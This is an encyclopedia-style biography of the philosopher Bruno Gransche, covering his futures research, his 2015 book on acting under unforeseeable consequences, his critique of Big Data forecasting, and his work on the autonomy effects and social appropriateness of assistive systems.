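# Bruno Gransche: German philosopher of technology and futures researcher

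## Education and career, from Heidelberg to Karlsruhe

Bruno Gransche is a German philosopher of technology and futures researcher. He took his doctorate at Heidelberg University in 2013 while working in Karlsruhe at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, which does applied research for clients including ministries and companies. He later worked at the University of Siegen and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He writes about what people can and cannot foresee, how assistive machines affect human competence and control, and the language people use to describe artificial intelligence.

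### Foresight, futures research and technology assessment

Futures research is the scholarly study of possible, probable and desirable futures, and of the ideas people hold about them in the present. Foresight is the organised practice of exploring several possible futures to prepare decisions, without claiming to predict which will happen. For example, a ministry might want to know which areas of science to fund over the coming decade. A foresight team would collect early signs of change, question experts, draw up several contrasting scenarios and discuss them with the ministry. Fraunhofer ISI lists horizon scanning (the search for early signs), surveys and scenario building among its foresight department's methods. In a Delphi survey, a common type, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before they judge again.

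*Foresight* (Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues, 2024), a chapter that Gransche co-wrote, reports that the names for the field have always been in flux and cites his 2015 book on the point. It quotes one definition of foresight as "the systematic debate of complex futures" and an older one, from 1995, that ties it to finding the areas of research likely to bring the greatest economic and social benefit. The first definition describes a discussion, while the second describes a way of choosing what to fund. Gransche's early work at ISI fits the second, though his philosophical interests are much closer to the first.

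Technology assessment examines the likely effects of a technology in order to advise policymakers and the public. Armin Grunwald, who heads KIT's institute for the subject, has also run the office that advises Germany's federal parliament on scientific and technical change, according to WiHoforschung's *Developing options for shaping technological development processes*. According to Cuhls and colleagues, researchers did much of their foresight work in the 1970s and early 1980s under the heading of technology assessment, and the two fields separated later, when foresight teams began looking for opportunities as a balance to the attention assessors gave to harm.

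### Fraunhofer ISI and the Heidelberg doctorate

Gransche studied philosophy at Heidelberg. In the preface to his first book, *Vorausschauendes Denken* (2015), he thanks the philosopher Martin Gessmann for setting him on the way to a doctorate at Heidelberg and for trusting him throughout his studies. It is unclear what else he studied or when he finished his first degree.

He joined ISI's foresight group, then called the Competence Center Foresight, in April 2009. The date comes from an old staff page of the institute, which the online dictionary PONS reproduces as a sample of translated text. It is consistent with *Foresight Process* (Cuhls, Ganz and Warnke, 2009), which in August 2009 listed him among 23 ISI contributors to a report for the Federal Ministry of Education and Research.

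The ministry had started the process in autumn 2007 to find out which areas of research would matter in the long term. Teams from ISI and its sister institute IAO in Stuttgart mapped the developments they expected over the next 10 to 20 years in 14 established fields, such as health research, energy and nanotechnology. They held workshops and interviews, measured which topics were growing in the scientific literature, sought out young researchers, questioned leading international experts twice, and ran an online survey with 2,659 valid responses. To count as a "future topic", a subject had to seem likely to still be on the research agenda in ten years and meet most of six further criteria, including pioneering knowledge, quality of life and a fit with the strengths of German science and business.

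The more original part of the work came after that. The teams looked for subjects that fell between the ministry's existing programmes and grouped them into seven new fields:

- human-technology cooperation
- deciphering ageing
- sustainable living spaces
- "ProductionConsumption2.0"
- models and simulations that cross disciplines and scales
- time research
- sustainable energy solutions

It is hard to tell how much of this is Gransche's work, because he arrived about two months before the teams finished selecting topics and the imprint lists names without matching them to chapters. But he knew the process well enough to write about its lessons three years later with his ISI colleague Philine Warnke (Warnke and Gransche (2012), in *Foresight und Systemblick*). The chapter on human-technology cooperation opens with a difficulty that also runs through his later writing. It says that machines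 are taking over functions that only people used to perform, but that established ways of speaking cannot describe the new relationship properly. It rejects treating machines as subjects that act from a consciousness of their own, and uses "human-technology team" as a stopgap in place of "terms yet to be developed".

Gransche wrote his dissertation alongside this job, between 2010 and 2013. He lists his main fields at the institute in those years as foresight, the shifting boundary between humans and technology, technology assessment and civil security research. In April 2013 he submitted the thesis at Heidelberg under the title "In Zukunft im Unfall", roughly "In Future, in the Accident". The subtitle describes it as a philosophical contribution to dealing with new phenomena of *Akzidenz*, his umbrella term for anything unforeseen that happens to people, from accidents to sudden ideas.

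Gessmann was the first examiner and encouraged Gransche to give futures research a prominent place even in a philosophical dissertation. The second examiner was Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology who had admitted Gransche to a research colloquium in Darmstadt. Hubig also worked with Gransche and others on a final report about autonomy and control in new kinds of human-machine interaction, which is listed in TU Darmstadt's *Veröffentlichungen Hubig*. He sat on the advisory board of the book series that published the thesis.

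That book, *Vorausschauendes Denken* ("Thinking Ahead"), came out with the Bielefeld publisher transcript in 2015 and is about how people can act when they cannot foresee the consequences. In the preface, Gransche thanks ISI for taking him on as a philosopher, which he calls unusual for the institute. He credits Warnke with mentoring him there, and both Warnke and Kerstin Cuhls, two of the three editors of the ministry report, with much of his understanding of futures research at the time. He also regrets that philosophy and futures research have so little contact. He wrote the book to introduce each field to the other, and he attributes its length, over 400 pages, to having to explain to one field what the other takes for granted.

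According to his 2015 author's note, Gransche was still doing research at ISI while teaching at KIT. It is not clear when he began teaching at KIT or which courses he gave.

### Siegen and KIT

He next worked at the University of Siegen on social appropriateness, which concerns whether conduct fits the situation, the people present and the customs that apply, and whether a machine's conduct could. His publications on the subject include a 2022 journal article with four co-authors, listed on PhilArchive, and a 2024 volume he edited with Jacqueline Bellon and Sebastian Nähr-Wagener, listed on PhilPeople. The dates of the Siegen post and the unit it belonged to are uncertain. The publications are of little help in dating it, since an edited volume can appear long after the research, but KIT was presenting him as a member of its staff by February 2022.

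He worked there at the Institute of Technology Futures, which KIT founded in April 2017 to study past and present ideas of future technology using philosophy, sociology and history (KIT, *Zukunftsforscher*, 2017). The institute now has four departments, including philosophy (KIT, *Institute of Technology Futures*). This is why some sources list Gransche under the institute and others under the Department of Philosophy.

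KIT's 2022 press release *Designing Technology for Users* introduced Gransche through his work on LeDiLe, short for the German for "forms of life in digitised lifeworlds". The project belonged to a research cluster that received 2.75 million euros from the federal research ministry, of which 550,000 went to KIT. It was meant to give developers tools for anticipating how people will use a product. Gransche started from what philosophers of technology call multistability, which means that different people use the same device in different ways, often ones its makers did not foresee. For example, carmakers expected passengers in self-driving cars to read, watch videos or sleep, but did not plan for the couple who filmed a sex video with the autopilot on.

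From this Gransche concluded, as he told the university's press office, that designers are "not responsible for the relationship users actually have to" a technology, but are responsible for the possibilities it opens. This distinction is hard to apply. If developers often cannot foresee what people will do with a product, they cannot foresee all the possibilities it opens either, and someone still has to decide how far they are responsible for the ones nobody foresaw. The project sought to help developers foresee more of them, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

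It is unclear whether Gransche has a habilitation, the qualification above the doctorate in German universities, which usually requires a second major thesis. No place or date for one is established. A scholar with a habilitation and a licence to teach, but no professorship, may use the title *Privatdozent* (private lecturer), shortened to "PD" before the name. KIT's philosophy department lists Gransche only as "Dr. phil." on its staff page, *Dr. phil. Bruno Gransche*, but the page is undated, so he may have completed a habilitation since. For the same reason, the page does not establish what post he holds in 2026. The 2024 foresight chapter still gives KIT as his affiliation.

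### Two collective texts

Two texts that Gransche co-wrote best show his place among his colleagues. The earlier is a discussion paper on the technology assessment of socio-technical futures, published in German in 2016 and in English in 2019. ITAS, KIT's institute for technology assessment, lists 23 authors. Lösch is listed first, and the others include Grunwald and Dirk Hommrich, whom Gransche had thanked in his 2015 preface as a philosophical sparring partner. The names after Lösch's are in two alphabetical series, with Gransche in the second, so their order doesn't indicate who wrote what.

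The title proposes assessing imagined futures themselves, whereas assessors normally study a technology and its effects. "Socio-technical futures" covers the scenarios, simulations, visions and utopias in which people picture a technology together with the society around it. These imagined futures have effects long before anyone can check them. When KIT opened the Institute of Technology Futures, it likewise argued that the visions in circulation strongly influence what users and developers expect and do. The historian Heike Weber gave the example of the mobile phone. In the late 1980s its makers had travelling businessmen in mind, public debate focused on the same group, and ordinary people asked why they should ring their grandmother from the supermarket. Her colleague Marcus Popplow suggested that self-driving cars, which many expect to solve traffic problems, may worsen them once it becomes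 fashionable to send the car out alone for butter.

With this approach, an assessor asks not only whether self-driving cars will reduce traffic, but also who expects them to, on what grounds, and which roads, laws and research budgets already follow from that expectation. These questions can be investigated now, even when the technology barely exists and its effects cannot yet be studied. But a parliament cannot learn whether a technology will do harm from even a good study of what people hope and fear about it, so the approach works best as an addition to the older kind of assessment.

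The later text is the 2024 chapter, which marks fifty years of foresight. Gransche was the only one of its seven authors from outside ISI; the others included Cuhls and Warnke. Cuhls and colleagues describe the field's history as a move from prediction to open futures. The pioneers of "futurology" assumed that human development follows a single line, driven by science and technology, and tried to predict where it would lead. This approach dominated from the 1950s to the 1970s. A second approach emerged in the 1960s, when researchers began comparing several possible futures to think about present choices.

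One of their cases shows how gradual the change was. In 1973 an ISI researcher built three scenarios for the future of waste, which was an advance on a single forecast. But he did not explain how he had constructed them, and he still looked for the one most likely future, which he concluded lay somewhere between the three. In later practice, a team takes a set of key factors, works out several ways each could develop, and combines these into plausible and internally consistent scenarios, often with help from the people the decision will affect.

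The chapter's own evidence shows a less linear history than its headings suggest. Researchers in the early 1970s already treated forecasts as "working material" rather than facts, and prediction remains common in economics. The history is also written by insiders, since most of the authors have worked at the institute whose projects supply many of the examples. The German research ministry has recognised futures research as a small academic subject since 2019 (2020 elsewhere in the chapter), but chairs in foresight are still rare. This scarcity may partly explain why Gransche, a futures researcher with a doctorate in philosophy, has made his career in an applied institute and in university research projects.

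## The 2015 book: acting when consequences cannot be foreseen

In 2014, Gransche published a 22-page survey article in the journal *Philosophische Rundschau*, listed on PhilArchive under a title that translates as "Philosophy and Futures Research: Current Contributions to the Concept of the Future". His 2015 book, *Vorausschauendes Denken*, is much more ambitious. In it, he argues that people now set off events whose consequences nobody can foresee, that better forecasts cannot solve this problem, and that societies should learn to cope with surprises instead. It is unclear whether any journal reviewed the book. PhilArchive counts one citation of it and two of the survey article, though such counts miss many citations.

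### Responsibility and decisions

Gransche starts from the philosopher Rüdiger Bubner's claim that answering for one's actions and their attributable consequences is part of human dignity. People can do this only if they can trace a consequence back to a decision. Gransche thinks they are losing this ability because so many people and machines now contribute to each outcome.

He also thinks they are losing the ability to decide at all. To decide, a person must expect the options to turn out differently and have a reason to prefer one outcome. In his example, a walker can take a long path through a forest or a short one along a main road. If she chooses the forest for its clean air, she accepts the small chance that a branch will fall on her. If she does not know where either path leads and tosses a coin, a branch may still hit her, but she has not weighed that possibility against anything.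 Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Gransche calls a possible harm a risk when someone accepts it in making a decision, and a danger when it comes from outside. When the walker tosses a coin, the branch is therefore a danger rather than a risk.

According to Gransche, people today are almost always in the position of the coin-tosser. One reason is social. People decide while guessing what others expect of them, and their decisions then change those expectations. Another reason is technical. Drivers used to repair their own cars, but now even a garage needs a computer to find the fault. Technology has also moved into homes and bodies, for example in houses that call an ambulance and implants that let deaf people hear, so social and technical complexity compound each other.

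This overstates the problem. Someone who cannot repair a modern car can still be fairly sure that it will start in the morning, and probably surer than the owner of an older car that any hobbyist could fix. A device can be very hard to understand and still behave predictably, so Gransche needs cases where people cannot predict what a technology will do, not just cases where they cannot explain how it works.

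### The Promethean gap and new hazards

He finds better cases with the help of Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. Anders observed that utopians cannot produce what they imagine, while modern people cannot imagine what they produce. He called this distance the Promethean gap, after the Titan whose name means "forethinker". Gransche argues that nobody can close this gap any longer. The builders of the bomb made a device that worked as they designed it, even if they could not picture what it would do to a city. A genetically modified organism, by contrast, continues to grow, reproduce and evolve without the person who released it.

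Gransche's word for this is *anstellen*, which can mean to switch something on or to get up to mischief. German speakers ask children what they have *angestellt*, but ask adults what they have done. Gransche notes that parents are liable for their children and asks who is liable for these adults.

Gransche calls the resulting threat a new hazard (*Neogefahr*). A meteorite is a danger because it comes whatever anyone decides, while a bet is a risk because the gambler accepts the possible loss. A new hazard results from human action, but nobody was able to weigh, choose or control it. Gransche holds that technical progress cannot remove such hazards, because it produces them. He accepts that ordinary risks remain and that seat belts are still useful. But he thinks modern societies wrongly treat new hazards as risks too, as if somebody could weigh the damage from a nuclear meltdown against the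 expected benefits.

The history of the ozone layer is a problem for this view. Manufacturers used CFCs in fridges and spray cans for decades because the gases seemed harmless. Nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer, which makes CFCs a new hazard by Gransche's definition. But in the 1970s chemists worked out what the gases were doing, governments later agreed to phase them out, and industry replaced them. The unforeseeable hazard had become a risk that people could assess, and they used prediction and new technology to reduce it. So "new hazard" seems to describe what people know at a particular time rather than a permanent kind of threat.

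### The case against better forecasts

People can only prepare for what they can imagine. Gransche argues that more careful anticipation will not help people whose imagination has fallen behind their actions, because anticipation depends on that same imagination. Models can make things worse when people forget how much the models leave out, because people then base their decisions on the model but act in a world that differs from it. Attempts to prepare can also create hazards. He cites researchers who altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in the laboratory to make it more infectious, because a similar mutation might have arisen naturally.

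Gransche relies heavily on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In some systems the parts interact in many ways and have no slack between them, so a small fault can spread through the whole system. Perrow concluded that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, whatever the operators do, and nuclear power stations were his most extreme example. Gransche considers genetic engineering even harder to control. A technician can find and replace a faulty sensor, but Gransche compares gene therapy to dealing with a misprint somewhere in a library by adding a correct copy of the book and hoping that readers pick it up. The comparison suited the methods of the time, but researchers can now edit a chosen place in the genome.

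Perrow's theory supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gransche draws. Perrow could not foresee when or how a particular reactor would fail, but he did forecast that some reactor would, and that forecast is good enough to base a decision on. He concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist.

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 does not fit Gransche's thesis well either. The plant stood on the coast in an earthquake zone, and the tsunami flooded the emergency generators in its basement. Gransche reads this as an "accident of knowledge", the theorist Paul Virilio's phrase for a breakdown of foresight itself. But he also reports that people had already identified the problem and classified it as a safety risk, and the people in charge failed to act on it.

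### Coping with the unforeseen

Gransche's alternative begins by treating technology as a medium, a space that opens some possibilities and closes others, whereas people usually think of a technology as a means to an end, like a hammer for driving in nails. He draws here on Hubig and another philosopher, Gerhard Gamm. Cloth, for example, lets a tailor make a shirt or trousers but not a sword. A computer opens far more possibilities, since it can replace a book, a calculator or a record player. People live within this medium and mostly notice it only when something breaks.

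This matters for foresight because nobody can list in advance everything that a medium makes possible. Often people can tell only afterwards whether an unexpected use was an accident or an invention. Gransche reports an objection from Armin Grunwald and Yannick Julliard that this view obscures the people who act and makes responsibility diffuse. He suggests that some philosophers' mantra-like talk of "the medium" may have provoked the criticism. But the problem remains whatever the wording, because treating technology as a medium that surrounds everyone makes it harder to identify the company responsible for a particular harm.

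Gransche uses the term social resilience for people's ability to be ready to recover from an accident they cannot foresee. The usual protections, such as helmets and insurance, depend on knowing roughly what may happen. Insurance also fails when the damage is greater than anyone could pay for, and the public bears the loss while the company keeps its earlier profits. A resilient society, in his sense, stays recognisably itself while it changes. It can connect something new to what already exists without forcing the new into old categories or giving up the old.

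He thinks people make such connections by telling stories. He draws on the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who described how experience shapes what people expect, and on the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who described how a plot joins very different events into a whole. An accident interrupts what came before, but a story can include the interruption and still make sense. Gransche uses music to show how later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. "Blue Bossa" and "Over the Rainbow" both begin with an octave leap, so a listener learns which tune the first two notes belong to only on hearing the third. Similarly, whether a flood was the start of a town's decline or of its rebuilding may depend on what the town does next.

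Stories also let people draw on experiences they have not had, but those experiences are in the past, and the hazards that worry Gransche are new by definition. Stories can prepare people to be surprised, but it is less clear how they would help anyone decide what to do about an unknown virus. Resilience also depends on forecasts more than he acknowledges. A hospital that keeps spare beds and equipment has to guess what kinds of emergency it will need them for.

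Gransche brings these ideas together under *Akzidenz*, the umbrella term from his dissertation. It covers several things whose German names end in *-fall*, including *Unfall* (accident), *Zufall* (chance) and *Einfall* (a sudden idea), as well as innovations, symptoms and disturbances. He concludes that a society that prevents all accidents also prevents the new, because both depend on the same openness. His clearest example is genetic mutation, which causes hereditary disease but was also necessary for humans to evolve. He makes a similar point about research bans, such as limits on embryonic stem cell research. Supporters of a ban weigh the hypothetical harm from hypothetical uses of hypothetical results against the certain suffering existing diseases cause.

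This is a good argument against trying to make everything safe, but few people propose that, and it gives no way to decide how much safety to give up or where. Flying has become far safer over the decades while manufacturers have kept developing new aircraft, so preventing accidents does not always prevent innovation. It also matters who is harmed. The sociologist Ulrich Beck, who coined the term "risk society", wrote that modern risks threaten rich and poor alike. Gransche objects that people with a second home far away could leave after Chernobyl. The same objection applies to his praise of openness, since the people who gain from an innovation are often not the people harmed by its accidents.

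### Genetic forecasts

The book's most concrete example is the genetic test. Doctors have long forecast the course of illnesses their patients already have, but a genetic test gives healthy people a forecast of illnesses they may never get. Gransche argues that the test gives these people a new responsibility, because others can blame them for not having taken it. He finds this implication in a 2013 article by the actor Angelina Jolie, who described her preventive mastectomy and called for more women to have access to testing.

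Gransche cites D. G. R. Evans and colleagues (2009), who studied 211 women with mutations in the BRCA genes, which normally help cells repair DNA. As a precaution, 40% had both breasts removed and 45% had their ovaries removed. Removing both breasts lowers the chance of breast cancer by about 90%. Gransche points out that nobody knew whether a particular woman would develop cancer without the operation, and that nobody can find out afterward. If she stays healthy, the surgery may have saved her or may have been unnecessary. He uses this case to introduce what he calls the Delphi effect, in which a forecast shapes events because people believe it, whether or not it is true. The opposite is the Cassandra effect, in which a forecast is true but nobody believes it.

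He is right about the individual woman, but researchers can check the forecast for groups by following many carriers, including those who decline surgery, and counting how many develop cancer. Standard estimates put a carrier's lifetime risk of breast cancer at over 60%, compared with about 13% for women in general, and her risk of ovarian cancer is also many times the average. Gransche leaves such figures out of his discussion, so the operations look like an extreme reaction to a vague warning rather than a hard but reasonable choice.

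He also conflates BRCA testing with a much weaker kind of forecast. Companies were selling consumers genetic tests for as little as $99, and many of their forecasts relied on association studies, which look for gene variants that are more common in people with a disease. Such variants often change the risk only slightly. Gransche cites Augustine Kong and colleagues (2009), who found a variant that raises the risk of type 2 diabetes by 30% if it comes from the father and lowers it by 10% if it comes from the mother. A forecast from before this discovery could therefore be badly wrong. He suggests that a 30% increase in breast cancer risk could shrink to 3% in the same way, and writes that many women have surgery because of "such forecasts". But the women in the study by Evans and colleagues carried BRCA mutations, which raise the risk about fivefold, and the diabetes finding has no bearing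 on these mutations.

His explanation of the finding is wrong as well. Gransche attributes the difference between the parents to the Y chromosome, which comes from the father, and to mitochondrial DNA, which comes from the mother. Women have no Y chromosome, so it cannot explain their risk of breast cancer. Kong and colleagues studied variants on ordinary chromosomes, which everyone inherits from both parents, and found these effects near imprinted genes. The cell switches off one parent's copy of an imprinted gene, so the effect of a variant can depend on which parent it came from. The mistake does not affect his point that nobody can check an averted forecast in the individual case, but it weakens his case that genetic forecasts are arbitrary.

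### The oracle of Big Data

A year after the book, Gransche's *The Oracle of Big Data* (2016) applied his doubts about forecasting to predictions from very large data sets. *Ethics of Big Data*, the introduction to the same journal issue, noted that the term "Big Data" wavered between a buzzword and a meaningful technical concept (Nerurkar, Wadephul and Wiegerling 2016). Gransche mainly criticizes a 2008 article in which the journalist Chris Anderson announced that theory was becoming obsolete. Scientists normally form a hypothesis and then test it, but Anderson argued that with enough data, algorithms could find patterns nobody had thought to look for, and that "correlation is enough".

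Gransche replies that data always depend on some theory. Somebody decides what to measure and builds the instruments, and even GPS positions depend on the theory of relativity. He also argues that people cannot decide what to do from a correlation alone. If an algorithm finds that teachers are often depressed, anyone who wants to help must know whether teaching makes people depressed or whether people prone to depression become teachers. Large data sets also contain meaningless correlations. For example, someone in the world probably dies each time Gransche takes a breath, but his breathing does not cause the deaths. People see at once that such a link would be absurd, but a share-trading program might act on a similar pattern, and people would see only that the price had changed.

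Gransche's deeper worry is that users have to take some systems' predictions on faith. Scientists who publish a forecast can state their assumptions and margin of error, so others can criticise it. But when a system draws on more data than anyone could survey, its users cannot retrace how it arrived at a prediction. He therefore compares such systems to ancient oracles, which had power because people believed in them, not because they were accurate. The sociologist Elena Esposito, whose work he cites, also compared algorithmic prediction with divination in a lecture, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin.

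Gransche thinks scientists can learn something from prophecy. The ancient stories show that a prophecy can change events, as when Oedipus fulfils his by trying to escape it. Scientists, he argues, tend to see themselves as outside observers and forget that people react to forecasts. In *Science without Philosophy*, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2018) examined the same problem through the paradox that a prediction can prevent the future it describes. This part of Gransche's argument holds up well. If the police send more patrols to a district because a program predicts crime there, they will probably record more crime there, and the program will seem to have been right.

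The argument is weaker when the thing being forecast does not react to the forecast, as with a hurricane's path. By 2026, AI models trained on past weather had clearly improved forecasts, including those of hurricanes. Meteorologists cannot follow every step of the models' calculations, but they can test the results by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. Gransche wrongly treats a prediction that nobody can retrace as one that nobody can test. His point about theory still holds, because meteorologists use physical simulations to reconstruct much of the past weather from which these models learn. A forecast of the number of deaths from a hurricane can also still prove wrong because people heed the warning and leave the coast.

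## Assistive systems: control, competence and good manners

While writing about the limits of forecasting, Gransche also studied machines designed to predict what their users want. Assistive systems support people in everyday tasks and adapt to them. Examples include a heating system that learns when a family gets up and an app that suggests what to buy. These systems save people effort partly by deciding things for them, and Gransche and his colleagues first asked what people lose as a result. Later they asked whether such a system can and should behave in a way that suits the people around it.

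### The report on autonomy and control

The first project ran in 2013 and 2014. Its final report, *Wandel von Autonomie und Kontrolle durch neue Mensch-Technik-Interaktionen. Schlussbericht* (2014), examined how new kinds of interaction with machines change people's autonomy and control. Gransche and Shala wrote it with Simone Kimpeler, Christoph Hubig, Suzana Alpsancar and Sebastian Harrach. Fraunhofer's record lists the federal research ministry as the funder and describes the work as a preliminary project on technology for an ageing society. It is unclear whether the ministry also commissioned the report. A 227-page book edition came out the same year, without Kimpeler as an author.

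The team worked mainly by clarifying concepts, drawing on philosophy, sociology and cognitive science. Like Gransche's 2015 book, they treated technology as a medium. On this view, people who use an assistant are always somewhere between handing over control and keeping it. Hubig had pointed out that complete autonomy on either side would end the interaction. A family no longer interacts with a heating system that nobody can adjust, and the system isn't assisting them if it never does anything by itself.

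The main product was a set of questions called the AMTIR heuristic, after the German for "effects on autonomy and control in human-technology interactions". Gransche and Erdmann (2015), in *Gestaltungsoptionen technischer Assistenzsysteme unter dem Blickwinkel der Nachhaltigkeit*, explain how it works. It has 16 dimensions, which cover whether someone is dealing with a given technology at all, what kind of relation it is, and whether it is what it appears to be. Three of them, with Gransche and Erdmann's examples, are:

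| What the user wants to know | Easy to tell | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | a toaster or a bicycle | a phone whose apps covertly do more than they advertise |
| What will come of using it? | a dishwasher or a radio alarm | a learning algorithm, or many drugs taken together |
| Is it what it appears to be? | a computer game | the brake pedal of a newer car |

The brake pedal is on the list because it feels like a mechanical lever even though a complex system simulates the resistance under the driver's foot. Gransche and Erdmann call this staging. They do not object to staging as such, since games consist almost entirely of it and a realistic pedal presumably helps people brake.

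Each dimension has a version for users, for developers and for what the team calls governance, meaning the people involved or affected who negotiate what is allowed. With Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for example, which passes small tasks to human workers through a software interface, a user would ask whether a machine is really doing the work, and a developer would ask whether users should be able to tell. The people involved in governance would have to decide whether a company may hide its workers this way, given that most of us are more polite and sympathetic to people than to machines. If it may not, they would have to consider requiring it to disclose that the system includes humans.

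### What people gain and lose

The gains are comfort and relief from effort. The team described one of the losses on a project poster, TU Darmstadt's *Projektlinie „Neue Mensch-Technik-Relationen“*. Adaptive systems, from smart homes to search engines, prioritise whatever the user already wants. Users then live in what the team calls "mirror worlds", where they meet only themselves. They encounter fewer contrary opinions and minor obstacles, and it becomes harder to learn and practise.

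Users also lose some of their ability to coordinate with the system. When two people carry a sofa through a door, each has some idea of what the other expects, and they correct these ideas by talking. If a developer builds a picture of the typical user into a machine, its "expectations" are the developer's. But a system that tracks its users and changes its own behaviour forms something like expectations by itself, and users can no longer compare these with their own. A heating system that has tracked a family at home with flu for two weeks may run as if they were always in, and they may not find out why the house is warm at noon.

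The argument about mirror worlds is too general. It assumes that a system adapts by giving people more of what they like, but a language-learning app adapts by repeating the words a learner keeps getting wrong. Whether an adaptive system makes learning harder depends on what its developers designed it to do. It also matters which skill people lose. Few people need to know how to light a stove, but a driver who mostly lets the car drive may still have to take over in an emergency, with less practice than before. The coordination problem is harder to avoid, because it affects the language app as much as the heating. Developers can reduce it by showing users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct it.

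### Trying out the questions

Gransche and Erdmann offer the heuristic's questions as a way to find effects that designers would otherwise miss, and then to decide whether a system is desirable and under what conditions people should use it. The heuristic does not specify how much control designers should leave to users, and Gransche and Erdmann reject giving a technology a numerical autonomy score.

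They tried this in a workshop on home, shopping and transport assistants that help people live more sustainably. The participants were designers, developers and researchers, including some from Bosch and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The organisers singled out the three dimensions in the table as the most important for this purpose. One piece of advice was that a shopping assistant should be able to show the data and priorities behind a "sustainable" recommendation, because otherwise customers cannot distinguish it from advertising. Another was that it should not reduce everything to one score, because a middling score can hide extremes that cancel out. Participants suggested traffic-light colours as a compromise. Gransche and Erdmann add that the assistant should use little staging, because shoppers cannot check its data and have to trust it.

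According to Gransche and Erdmann, the participants found the heuristic enriching but wanted versions of the questions written for particular products. This is weak evidence that it works, because Gransche had helped to develop the tool and no second group did the same task without it. The topic was also awkward, because the workshop used questions meant to protect people's autonomy to look for ways of changing their behaviour. The participants noticed this tension and were critical of nudging, which steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. Gransche and Erdmann concede that enabling people to choose sustainably can easily become conditioning them to do so.

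### Should a machine have manners?

Gransche's next large project, poliTE, concerned technical systems that act in social situations, such as a voice assistant that may speak in front of guests. The Universities of Bielefeld and Siegen ran it jointly, again with money from the federal research ministry. Gransche wrote the open-access book *Theory and Practice of Sociosensitive and Socioactive Systems* (2022) with Jacqueline Bellon, Friederike Eyssel, Sebastian Nähr-Wagener and Ricarda Wullenkord. It gives the project's central question as whether technical systems "can and should" be able to interact in a socially appropriate manner. It calls a system sociosensitive if it can detect what is appropriate and socioactive if it can also act accordingly.

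The team first reviewed existing research by searching five literature databases, going through journals and conference proceedings, and surveying a mixed group of specialists and lay people. They collected about 5,000 publications in a public database and sorted them by topic. The theories they found differ on what appropriateness is. Game theorists explain it as a way for people to coordinate, while the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw manners as a mark of class. The linguist Richard Watts placed conduct on a spectrum from rude to over-polite, on which much appropriate behaviour goes unnoticed. Bellon and colleagues concluded that appropriateness can have no universal definition.

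They instead proposed a model of what affects whether people find conduct appropriate, called FASA for "FActors of Social Appropriateness". Its five factors are categories for organising the literature, unlike the five factors of personality in psychology, which researchers derived from statistical analysis of how people describe themselves and others.

### The five factors at a dinner party

Suppose Anna has invited her manager and a colleague to dinner. The speaker in her kitchen normally reads messages aloud, and her sister sends one about a biopsy result.

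The first factor Bellon and colleagues list is the type of action, conduct, behaviour or task. People judge an act as an example of a type, and one act can belong to several types. If the speaker reads out the message, it delivers news, which is its job, but it also interrupts a conversation and reveals a medical secret.

Situational context covers the time and place, the formality of the occasion and people's roles in it. Anna is hosting this evening, and her guests expect her attention. If she were alone at breakfast, she might be glad to hear the message while making coffee.

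Individual specifics are characteristics of the people involved, such as age, health and state of mind. If Anna is blind, a silent notice on a screen is no use to her. If she has been waiting all day for the result, she may want the speaker to interrupt.

Relations between interacting agents include closeness, familiarity, status and power. Anna might not mind an old friend hearing the news, but she might mind her manager hearing it, because her manager has a say in her promotion. The agents need not be human, so a designer should also consider how the guests feel about a smart speaker that can pick up their conversation.

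Standards of customary practice range from the habits of one family or company to general norms that people can justify ethically. Anna's family may be used to hearing each other's messages, but most people would still consider medical news private. The sister also wrote to Anna, not to everyone at the table.

The speaker cannot perceive any of these factors directly. It has only what Bellon and colleagues call observables, such as voices, the time and the words of the message, and these need interpretation. In their example, a display reading 19 °C means a comfortable room on a thermostat, but on a kettle it means that the tea will take a while. An observable that gives an observer a meaningful clue is an indicator. Two unfamiliar voices in Anna's kitchen could indicate guests or just a television. The word "biopsy" suggests that the message is private, but the speaker must process the message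 to detect that word.

The factors also overlap. Time, for example, belongs both to the situation and to the type of action. Bellon and colleagues therefore add tree diagrams that designers can read in either direction. A designer whose device has only a microphone can look up which aspects of appropriateness sound might reveal, and one interested in status can look up what the device would have to detect.

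The model does not rank these factors, so it does not settle what the speaker should do. If Anna is blind, she needs spoken notices, but her manager's presence is a reason for the speaker to stay silent. The speaker could reasonably say only that a message has arrived and let Anna decide whether to hear it. A sensible designer could have thought of this without the model, but one who worked through the list would be less likely to choose the silent notice and forget about blind users.

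### From people to machines

Most of the theories behind the model describe how people treat each other. The same five authors, with Wullenkord listed first, addressed this difficulty in a 2022 article in *Socially Acceptable Robot Behavior*, a special issue of the journal *Interaction Studies*. They present the model to robot researchers and stress that findings about people may not hold for machines. In the book, Bellon and colleagues also write that some conditions of appropriate conduct are the same for machines as for people and others are very different. If a friend blurted out Anna's news, the friend could be embarrassed and apologise sincerely, and Anna might forgive the mistake because of that. It is not obvious what a speaker could do to achieve the same effect.

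Experiments with robots avoid this problem because they measure how people react to a machine. In one experiment discussed in the book, a robot barista commented on a conversation between two customers. The researchers varied whether its comments were positive or negative, and whether the customers were relatives or in a job interview. Bellon and colleagues use the case to show that the importance of each factor depends on the situation, and that a single factor can be decisive. However, each experiment can test only a few of the enormous number of combinations the model allows.

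Bellon, Gransche and Nähr-Wagener edited two volumes that treat the subject more broadly. *Soziale Angemessenheit* (2022) is largely about people. Its contributors ask why someone may act differently at home or on a stage than in an office, and what an observer has to know about the world to judge whether conduct is appropriate. *Technology Socialisation?* (2024) is about machines. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, its title refers both to how people are socialised by and with technology and to the question of how far technology itself could be socialised. One chapter deals with "probability parrots", apparently a play on "stochastic parrots", a critical name for language models.

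The effect of machines on people's own manners connects this work to the earlier report. If Anna's children grow up with a speaker that obeys even rude orders, they may get less practice in asking politely. A speaker that required "please" might give them more, but its manufacturer would then help decide what counts as good manners in millions of homes. Customs differ between families, as they do in the model, so one standard setting would suit some homes badly.

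### What designers can do with the model

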